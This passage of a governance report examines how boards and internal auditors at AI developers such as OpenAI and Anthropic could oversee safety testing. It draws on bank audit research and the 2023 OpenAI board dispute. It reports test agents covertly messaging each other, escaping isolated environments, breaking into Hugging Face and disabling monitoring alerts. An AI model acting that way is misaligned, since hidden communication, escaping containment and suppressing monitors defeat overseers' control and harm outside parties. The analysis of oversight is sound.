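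That testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. The lack of resistance is harder to interpret, because management may accept the committee's authority or may simply have lost little by agreeing. OpenAI has not published the reasons for the two delays or how long they lasted.

### Whether the committee has its own staff

OpenAI's nonprofit probably has no staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though nobody outside OpenAI can be sure. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence of any, although the nonprofit had hired people for grant-making and general operations. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

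Under the 2024 arrangements, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee has regular contact with members of the safety and security teams. But the leaders want the release, and the teams work for them. The committee can refuse to approve a model, but it depends on management for nearly all the evidence behind that decision.

The events before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 show how much can happen without reaching the committee. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that AI agents in separate test environments were leaving each other messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to an evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed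 the tests three days later.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about any of this before the break-in. The committee has been overseeing the investigation since then. An internal auditor might also have missed what the messages meant, but would have had reason to ask who had decided the evaluation could continue and whether the board knew.

The committee could get staff if it wanted them. Under the California memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the employees and other resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee wanted five engineers to check test results, and the nonprofit's board agreed that it needed them, management could not refuse on grounds of cost.

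Borrowing engineers would be a quick but weak solution, because they would probably expect to return to jobs under the executives they had been checking. Hiring engineers directly would take longer but protect them better.

The memorandum also requires the company's board to have a separate Audit & Risk Committee made up only of independent directors. Internal auditors usually report to a committee of this kind, although the memorandum does not require the company to employ any. If OpenAI has or appoints a chief audit executive, it will have to choose which of two committees, on two different boards, that person reports to. An auditor who reported only to the Audit & Risk Committee could send it a finding about a failed safety test, but the other committee would have the power to stop the release. Sending such findings to both committees would solve this.

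### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. The foundation made Christiano a non-voting observer on the company's board, so the appointment seems to meet Delaware's requirement that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the nonprofit's directors not sit on the company's board.

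In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) doubts that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano describes joining the board as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices, and asks the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

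A director with this background can notice what is missing from a test report, which most part-time directors can't. That makes the committee less dependent on management's summaries. But Christiano also has a government post, and a committee member is unlikely to have time to go through test logs or interview the engineers. Christiano would probably get more out of a small audit staff than most directors would, because a specialist knows what to ask the staff for.

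### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an aspiration because AI models behave less predictably than aircraft. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed soon afterwards, had co-led the company's safety case programme.

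By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from one stage of its life to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists the stages as research, use by employees and release to the public. This improves on a procedure centred on release, because the Hugging Face incident happened during testing.

The board's role in the new reviews is loosely defined. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, so the committee may not see every review. A busy committee would need someone to tell it which ones to ask for.

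Safety cases would make an internal auditor's work easier because each claim can be checked. Suppose a safety case rests on the claim that a model in training cannot reach the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break out of their test environments. Auditors could look at the last ten successful attempts, see how quickly anyone reported them, and check whether the safety case changed as a result. In November OpenAI also began admitting embedded assessors from four outside organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*), but they answer to their employers, not to the board.

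### Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is overseen by an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version, staff reported on what a new model could do and how well its safeguards worked, and other teams commented. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether to proceed. Before releasing the model, they had to send the board and an outside trust their decision, the report on the model's capabilities, and the comments. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes a broader risk report every few months.

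Sending the comments along with the decision is useful because directors can read an objection itself, such as a security engineer's warning that the safeguards are inadequate, instead of management's summary of it. But the Responsible Scaling Officer is part of management. Jared Kaplan, who took the role in 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he was checking research that he helped lead.

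Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, made public in autumn 2026, describes a board committee on safety and risk with two members, according to a Reuters report on KSL. The members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan will be used to regulators who expect independent checks. Two part-time directors with no staff would find it hard to press management on a technical finding it had already explained away.

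The outside trust is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to CNA, it advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, but NDTV Profit notes that the filing gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

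The trustees are therefore poorly placed to settle an urgent dispute over one finding. If they thought management was wrong about a model due for release on Friday, they could advise against the release or lobby the directors. They could also replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but that would take much longer. The threat of doing so might be enough to stop the release, but the trustees would first have to know about the finding, and their main sources of information are the company's leaders.

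The co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is exempt from some of Nasdaq's independence rules. It is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance, so an executive will help select some of the people who oversee the executives.

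Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's to weigh safety against money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its board must balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its actions affect. If an audit finding implied a three-month delay, Anthropic's directors could openly consider the lost revenue, while OpenAI's could not. This difference may matter less than it seems, because directors at either company can disagree about how dangerous a model is without mentioning money.

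The press accounts of the filing do not mention an internal audit function. They focus on who controls the votes, so the omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic lacks one.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The published frameworks of the other large American developers also leave the decision with management. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils at DeepMind and Google approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. In Meta's framework from the same month, a leadership team decides whether to approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. xAI's August 2025 framework assigns an owner to each main type of risk.

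Microsoft's 2025 framework is the most explicit about audit. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a model, but the framework is subject to the company's "independent internal audit and board oversight". This formally connects the safety framework to the third line, internal audit, but does not show that Microsoft's auditors have ever examined a test for dangerous capabilities.

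Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta all have internal audit departments that report to board committees, as large listed companies normally do. They could use these departments to audit AI safety without creating a new unit or reporting line. The companies have not disclosed how much of this work they already do.

### The European code

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to calling for an internal audit function. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

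Commitment 8 of that chapter asks companies to divide responsibility for severe risks from their models into four roles, which correspond closely to the three lines and the board above them:

| Role in Commitment 8 | What it involves | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | First line |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking on risk management | Second line |
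| Assurance | Telling the board or a similar body whether risk management is adequate | Third line |
| Oversight | Supervising the whole process | Board |

The Code lists internal audit among the places where a company can put these responsibilities, but only "if available", so a company without auditors can still comply. The Code presumes that a company has met this part of the commitment if, among other things, it gives the assurance role to someone such as a chief audit executive and supports them with an internal audit function or an equivalent. Another condition is that the executive in charge of monitoring is not responsible for research or product development. A developer that wants to avoid arguments with the regulator has good reason to meet these conditions.

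OpenAI has published little about assurance. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary. The framework relies on "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to ensure the company follows its own rules, and does not mention internal audit. Those who can propose changes to it include the chief compliance officer and the general counsel, but no head of audit. OpenAI also uses outside auditors for information security, who check some of what an internal audit unit would, such as who can access model weights.

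This document is only a public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires, so OpenAI could have told the European regulator about an assurance role that the public can't see. A regulator could find out by asking who holds the role and whom that person reports to.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's internal governance practices for ensuring that it follows its own procedures. The law doesn't prescribe any particular practice, so a company could probably comply by having a compliance team that answers to the chief executive, if it described the team accurately. SB 53 also requires an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers.

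A developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty gives the framework some force, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep promises out of it. Not For Private Gain argues that this has happened at OpenAI, which wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy SB 53. Under that framework, OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, while the older *Preparedness Framework* commits it to working with outside testers in certain circumstances. OpenAI presents the newer document as a legal baseline and the older one as its fuller approach. Both accounts can be true, but the incentive remains, so a company with a good internal audit function might leave it out of its SB 53 framework to prevent a missed audit from becoming a legal violation.

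Having two frameworks also gives auditors two standards. In OpenAI's older document, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer one covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A gap in the protections against a mid-sized cyberattack could therefore count as a finding only under the newer document.

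Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closer to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to describe their internal governance but does not require them to employ auditors who report to the board.

### Stock exchange rules

The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, and gives newly listed companies a year to set one up. A company can hire an outside firm for the work, but not the one that audits its accounts. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 and withdrew it after companies objected to the cost. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are listed on Nasdaq and have internal auditors anyway.

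Anthropic has also chosen Nasdaq, so its listing probably won't require it to have internal auditors. It is likely to want some anyway, because federal law makes managers of listed companies assess their controls over financial reporting every year. OpenAI is reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner and would have the same reason to want them.

A department built for this purpose would mostly check financial records and the systems that produce them. The New York rule covers risk management in general, which could include AI safety, but an exchange is unlikely to remove a company because its auditors had never looked at a test for biological weapons. AI developers that go public will therefore probably have accountants who report to the board some time before they have anyone who can audit a model. The board could shorten the wait by including safety tests in the department's first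 audit plan and hiring people who understand them.

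## Whether an independent unit finds risks that management misses

No AI developer appears to have published an internal audit of its safety work. Evidence on whether auditors find what management misses therefore has to come from banks and accounting departments, and from past AI incidents in which auditors might have made a difference.

Auditors can find many problems and still add little if management already knew about most of them. Suppose a developer's safety tests have 100 serious flaws and its own safety team catches 80. Auditors who catch half of all flaws would find about 10 of the remaining 20, provided their methods have nothing in common with the safety team's. If they mostly reread the safety team's reports, they might still catch 50 flaws, but these would probably be the 50 easiest to see, and the safety team would already have caught nearly all of them.

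### Schuett's argument

Schuett expects auditors to find new risks mainly because they gain nothing from a release, while the people who test a model often do. Likewise, a security chief may be slow to pay for a test attack on defences they have just built, but an auditor can hire outside hackers to attempt one.

An independent unit would leave directors better informed. Schuett worries that a board could trust its company's safety framework without knowing that the company never put parts of it into practice. This worry has grown as boards have taken on a formal role in safety decisions.

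Schuett also wants auditors to take reports from whistleblowers. In one example, an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Going to a journalist could spread dangerous information. Confidentiality is less of a problem with an auditor, who works inside the company. The auditor can also take the case to the board without asking the research lead. Schuett admits that this is not a typical job for internal audit, but it may be the benefit that depends least on the auditors' technical skill, because the engineer supplies the expertise.

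One drawback of an independent unit is that it can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in that work, and that fixing them could have delayed the model by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can also benefit the company, and cites Google's chatbot Bard, whose mistakes in a public demonstration preceded a 9% fall in Alphabet's share price. The example makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because everyone could see Bard's errors, whereas a company that delays a model to fix a flaw in its risk assessment may never learn whether the flaw would have hurt anybody.

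Management can also capture the auditors, as it can in any industry. The limit most specific to AI is that few people know both AI and auditing, and nobody has an established method for auditing the most advanced models. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in audit. AI tools could ease the shortage of such people, though auditors who used a company's own model to check that company's safety tests might miss the same problems the model misses.

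### What the auditors would examine

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Each kind misses risks that the others partly cover. An audit of a model's behaviour does not protect against theft of the model. An audit of monitoring systems can establish whether the company would notice a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the weakness of governance audits with Equifax, an American credit agency that in 2017 had risk registers and incident procedures but left known software flaws unpatched until attackers used them.

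They also compare how fast each kind of audit loses its value, what it costs and what evidence it needs:

| Audit of | How fast the results go stale | Cost and disruption | Evidence needed | Suitable frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fast, because attacks and models keep changing | High | Test results, logs, sometimes the model itself | Every three to six months, for the highest risks or after an incident |
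| Systems | Moderately fast | Medium | Technical records, system documents, staff interviews | Yearly, plus automated checks |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Policies, board minutes, interviews, incident records | Yearly |

Most of the disagreement over access will concern the evidence in the first two rows. Gomez and colleagues sort it by sensitivity. Organisation charts and policies are fairly safe to share, and auditors can't plan their work without them. Procedures and system documents are more sensitive because an attacker could use them to get round a safeguard. Reviewers can still do useful work with these documents alone. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether outsiders could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model for dangerous purposes, and made recommendations without using the model.

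Auditors can learn from documents how a control is supposed to work, but they need interviews and incident records to learn whether it works that way. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX as an example, because the company had documented procedures that its staff systematically failed to follow.

The most dangerous evidence to share is technical, such as a model's weights or the logs of its reasoning. OpenAI once gave Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, rate-limited access to the private reasoning of two of its models for a fixed period. If a company refuses its auditors even this much access, they should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance. Otherwise, the board might read a clean report as evidence that the auditors had looked everywhere.

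### How often to look

Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year and their low-risk areas every two or three years. AI developers change too quickly for that schedule. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. A board that approved its audit plan in August would have been relying on an outdated picture of the threat by November.

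More frequent audits would take up the safety team's time, because the same few people would have to keep answering questions and finding documents. Gomez and colleagues therefore reserve quarterly or half-yearly audits for exceptional cases, and suggest rapid reviews for surprises. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, a third to a half of the usual time between major models.

Continuous auditing, in which software checks controls all the time, is faster and interrupts people less. But somebody has to audit the software, and perhaps also any software used to audit it. AI developers have a further difficulty that banks do not, because an automated audit tool would need protection from the models it was checking. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California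 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Evidence from banks

Banks offer the closest thing to a test of reporting lines, because some risk officers report to the board and others to the chief executive. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared the share returns and return on equity of listed American banks in 2007 and 2008. They controlled for the board's size and independence and the chief executive's shareholding. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board lost significantly less. The usual measures of good governance had little relation to performance, and sometimes a negative one.

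A chief risk officer who reports to the board counts as an independent unit, even though risk officers normally belong to the second line. The result is therefore direct evidence on whether the reporting line matters, but weaker evidence on whether an independent unit detects risks that management misses. A bank could have done better because its risk officer spotted bad mortgages that the chief executive had missed, or because its board was already cautious and would have avoided those mortgages anyway.

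Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, came closer to measuring risk itself. They scored just over 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among the five best-paid people in the company and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. The experience and activity of the board's risk committee also counted. Banks that scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower chance of extreme losses. From 1995 to 2010, banks with high scores in one year also tended to have a lower chance of extreme losses in the next.

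The study's index mostly measures how powerful risk officers are within management, although people sometimes cite the study as evidence for independence from management. A risk officer with a large salary and a seat among the executives can win an argument with the head of trading. An internal auditor, who stays out of trading decisions, would add little to the score. For an AI developer, the study arguably supports a stronger head of safety at least as much as a new unit outside the executive team.

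Neither study shows that changing the reporting line causes better results. A cautious bank is likely to hire a strong risk officer, give that person access to the board and also turn down dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli used the previous year's score, which helps to rule out the possibility that losses came first and changed the risk department, but it cannot rule out a long-standing cautious culture that produced both the strong risk department and the better results. The banks in both studies also went through the same crisis, so a risk officer who happened to dislike mortgages would have seemed skilled in 2008 regardless of the reporting line.

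A convincing test would assign reporting lines at random and wait for something to go wrong. No bank is likely to volunteer.

### Evidence on internal auditors

Matthew Ege's *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2015) combines several measures of the quality of internal audit departments into one score, using confidential data that the Institute of Internal Auditors collected from them. Companies with better departments were less likely to have a known case of management misconduct, even after Ege allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor.

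Researchers can only count the misconduct that comes to light, so this result is hard to interpret. Good auditors may expose more wrongdoing, which would make their companies look worse than they are and understate the auditors' benefit. They may also get problems fixed before outsiders hear of them, which would lower the count even if just as much misconduct occurred. Honest executives may also be more likely to pay for a good audit department.

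For *Internal audit quality and financial reporting quality*, Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) surveyed 189 heads of internal audit at large American companies about their departments' competence and independence. They compared the answers with signs of manipulation in each company's accounts, such as accounting adjustments that its ordinary business did not explain. Companies had fewer of these signs only when their internal audit department was both competent and independent.

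A simple calculation shows why this might be so. Let *c* be the chance that the auditors recognise a problem and *r* the chance that they report it once they have recognised it. The chance that the board hears about the problem is then:

*P* = *c* × *r*

If a team of brilliant engineers is controlled by management, with *c* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1, the board hears about 8% of problems. It also hears about 8% from a team of fearless accountants who can't read a test log, with *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.8. A team with 0.6 for both reaches 36%. Abbott and colleagues estimated a different formula, but it has the same practical implication, that a unit needs both competence and independence. An AI developer that relabels its safety researchers as auditors but leaves management in charge of their careers would have a team like the engineers. One that goes public and assigns its new financial auditors to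 the safety tests would have a team like the accountants.

Schuett lists other studies that link internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and lower perceived risk. Schuett also cites work by Steinbart and colleagues, perhaps the most relevant here, which found that internal audits of information technology can improve computer security. But even this evidence comes from fields where auditors know roughly what a good control looks like, and nobody knows that yet for a model that may behave differently when it detects a test.

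### An experiment that points the other way

*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) reports an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The experiment varied the level of fraud risk at a fictional company and whether the auditor would report to the audit committee or to management. Auditors who had to report a high risk to the audit committee felt more personally threatened and rated the risk lower than auditors who reported to management.

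A direct line to the board is supposed to have the opposite effect. Unlike the bank studies, this result is evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers decided who reported to whom. The most likely explanation is that a high rating has larger consequences when it goes to directors. A manager can look into a suspected fraud discreetly, while a committee may open an investigation, and executives may hold it against the auditor if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

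The experiment is limited because the auditors were rating a company on paper, with no actual fraud to find and no career at stake. They were also judging management's honesty, which might feel more like making an accusation than warning about a model's cyber capabilities would. Norman and colleagues measured *r* but not *c* in the formula above, so a board-level team might still recognise far more problems than a management team while softening each one slightly.

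Even so, the result suggests that having auditors report to the board is not enough on its own. A board can make high ratings more routine by asking for a rating on every major risk each quarter, with a written definition of "high". An auditor who regularly reports high ratings has less to fear from reporting another. The directors could also ask for the evidence behind low ratings as often as they do for high ones, since otherwise the safest choice for an auditor is to soften the rating.

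### What OpenAI's board did not know in 2023

The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 began with directors who thought they were missing information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

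The journalist Keach Hagey later reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Altman told the board a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India around the same time without the panel's approval, and that a director found out when an employee raised it in a corridor.

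An internal auditor would have had a good chance of catching both problems with the panel. The criterion was clear (the panel had to approve certain releases), the evidence was a short set of records, and checking them needed no knowledge of machine learning. This is the cheap governance audit that Gomez and colleagues describe. Toner did the auditor's job herself on that occasion, but part-time directors can't do that for every claim. Auditors are also used to questions like who owned the startup fund, because they routinely check whether executives have declared their outside interests.

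The launch of ChatGPT is different, because auditors might well have known about it in advance and still not told the board. Their job is to report on how the company controls risk, and OpenAI's staff did not expect the product to matter much. A chief executive who wants to keep a board informed has to do so personally.

It is also doubtful that audits would have prevented the crisis. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board that took over, replied to Toner that an outside law firm had reviewed the events and found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or security. If that is right, better assurance about safety would have addressed only part of the dispute. Auditors could still have given the directors a written record from people with no part in the dispute, which they lacked. The directors offered the public almost no evidence for their decision, and most of the staff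 sided with Altman within days. Such a record might have changed some minds, or the directors might have seen from it that their case was weaker than they thought.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes in detail what the company's staff noticed and when. It traces the trouble to training runs in May and June for research models that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. On 12 May one of them left a note for others in an internal service that stores software packages, and agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. On 26 May an agent used the same service to reach the internet.

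An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to agents using the message board to move through the network but let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the agents crashed the service on 4 July, the security team closed one route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. The people leading that response had wiped the message board by accident, and did not know about it or understand its significance. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations.

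By 8 July the agents had built another one. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, looking for answers to a test of hacking skill. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* describes further signs of trouble, including earlier tests in which something disconnected the monitoring systems. Reuters could not establish whether these were related to the attack. OpenAI told Reuters that the article contained several inaccuracies but did not respond when asked to describe them.

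OpenAI also had software that might have caught the agents. It reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour. By July it covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that employees used, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That probably overstates how well the software would have worked at the time, since the company improved it after the attack, knowing what to look for.

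The company accepts that it escalated early warnings badly. It wrote in its technical report, which Axios quotes, that early signals "could have" led to a faster response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have". The difference matters in assigning blame, because "could have" fits bad luck as well as bad management. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), complained that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders can't judge whether the on-call staff in June decided reasonably on poor information.

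### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's reply

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while it assured the public that the tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits and impose civil penalties. No court has yet tested the allegations.

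The lawsuit covers more than the events of July. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and some of the undisclosed cases may be minor. A board would still want to know whether it had been told about all the cases or only the public ones.

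OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened, and pointed to its technical report, the independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, the Associated Press reports. Bonta's office says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered.

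Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry, since Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. This is stronger evidence against the charge that OpenAI's models were unusually dangerous than against the charge that OpenAI overlooked warnings, because a company can face the same hazard as its competitors and still handle it worse.

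According to OpenAI, the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders who handled the July response, which fits a charge of missing the signs better than one of ignoring them. The on-call staff in June saw the activity but misjudged it. To show that OpenAI ignored the signs, California would need evidence that someone understood them and let the tests continue.

### What auditors could have caught

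The gap in monitoring was the easiest thing to find, and an auditor could have found it without predicting that agents would build a message board. The auditor could have compared a list of every evaluation that ran with reduced safeguards against a list of everything the monitoring software covered. That would have shown that OpenAI was testing hacking skills, with its usual protections turned down, in one of the places where its best monitor wasn't running.

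Management might have objected that the lack of monitoring there was not a finding, because no rule required it. A finding needs a criterion, and the missing rule could have been the real problem. Auditors can report that a policy is badly designed as well as that staff have broken it, but bad design is harder to argue, particularly against engineers who know the system better than the auditors do.

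Auditors could also have tested escalation, for example by picking five odd observations from the previous quarter's training runs and tracing who heard about each. If most had never been reported outside the team that made them, the board would have had a warning in the spring, before the attack. Auditors could also have checked who was able to approve a restart after an incident. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on both escalation and restart approval.

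It is much less certain that auditors would have found the technical weakness. In August a group of state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the environment, and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. Outside hackers working for the auditors might have found one of those flaws. An auditor could more reliably have pointed out that the supposedly offline agents were allowed to use a service connected to the internet, and asked what would happen if that service failed.

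Speed is the largest obstacle. If the team that saw the messages in late May had told the auditors at once, a rapid review of six to eight weeks would have finished between about 9 and 23 July. The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. The auditors could have warned the board before finishing the review, but if they had started only after the alert of 27 June, they would have had almost no chance of doing so in time. Only monitoring that also runs overnight can stop agents that work through the night, so auditors have to contribute earlier, by checking that the monitoring exists.

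A channel for whistleblowers also would not have helped much in May, since the people who saw the messages did not realise how much they mattered. It could have been useful in June or July if anyone disagreed with the decision to continue. The states that wrote to OpenAI in August also asked it to protect employees who report harmful conduct from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

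An independent unit may also share management's blind spots. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models choosing forbidden ways to finish hard tasks. Auditors with a computer-security background would probably have made the same mistake. They would have confirmed that the security team had closed the hole and changed the passwords, then reported that the matter was under control. The audit team would have needed someone who studies model behavior to ask why the agents had tried to get out.

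Auditors might have been more useful after the attack, for checking whether the promised repairs worked. In August OpenAI said that staff who receive the most severe kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. California alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the state says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours. If the allegation is accurate and the alert belonged in the most severe category, an auditor could have used two timestamps to show a clear breach of the published standard. Management could still have argued that an agent contacting a chatbot did not belong in that category.

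## Whether a separate unit divides the firm

Auditors can find real problems and still leave a company worse off if their presence makes everyone else less open or less careful. Executives and lawyers were arguing about this long before anyone raised the concern about AI.

Arthur Goldberg, a former US Supreme Court justice, was an outside director of the airline TWA, meaning he sat on its board but had no job at the company. He wanted the outside directors to have their own staff to check what management told them. He didn't get it, and he left the board in 1972. Sommer, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, recalled in his speech *Directors and the Federal Securities Laws* (1974) that the idea made headlines and met with a prompt and often thoughtful "repudiation".

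Goldberg was reacting to boards that did very little. An officer of a very large company told Sommer that directors at its board meetings each found a stack of handsome documents at their place and leafed through it while the chairman ran through the agenda. He usually timed it to end when the directors reached the bottom of the stack.

The law professor Melvin Eisenberg wanted stronger boards too, but in 1976 he rejected separate staff because he expected their relationship with management to be inefficient and adversarial. DeMott (1977), in *Reweaving the Corporate Veil*, also worried that executives might strongly resent the staff's inquiries and that some work would inevitably be duplicated. As a precedent, DeMott cites the public directors Congress put on the board of the Union Pacific railroad in the nineteenth century, who complained that the other directors treated them "as spies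 and antagonists".

The railroad is a poor guide to internal audit because the government imposed those directors on the company. A board that hires its own auditors is less likely to see them as spies, though the executives still might.

Some companies tried something milder than Goldberg's plan. According to Sommer, Texas Instruments gave one outside director extra resources to monitor the executives, and General Foods had an assistant secretary whose duties included getting the directors whatever information they wanted.

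### The objection applied to an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer moves its safety testers out of the research division and into a unit that reports to the board. A researcher who used to tell the testers over lunch that a model had done something odd may now wait until there is an innocent explanation, because the remark could end up in a board paper. The firm is unlikely to notice the loss, because it has no record of what researchers hold back.

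The engineers who train the model may also start to treat safety as the unit's job. Flaws would then take more work to fix, because much of a model's behaviour depends on choices about data and rewards that engineers make long before an auditor sees anything. An engineer might fix a flaw in an afternoon at the design stage, when the same flaw would take weeks to repair after training.

Managers could become more passive. A research manager who expects the board to second-guess every decision has less reason to propose a new safeguard or an early pause, and may wait for instructions instead.

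Finally, the directors could hear from the head of safety that a model's tests were adequate and from the unit that they were not. Part-time directors couldn't tell who was right, and they might side with whichever person they liked better. Both teams might then put their effort into winning the argument.

These costs come on top of the friction and delay that Schuett lists, and they could remain even if every audit finished on time.

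### Why executives might tell a strict board less

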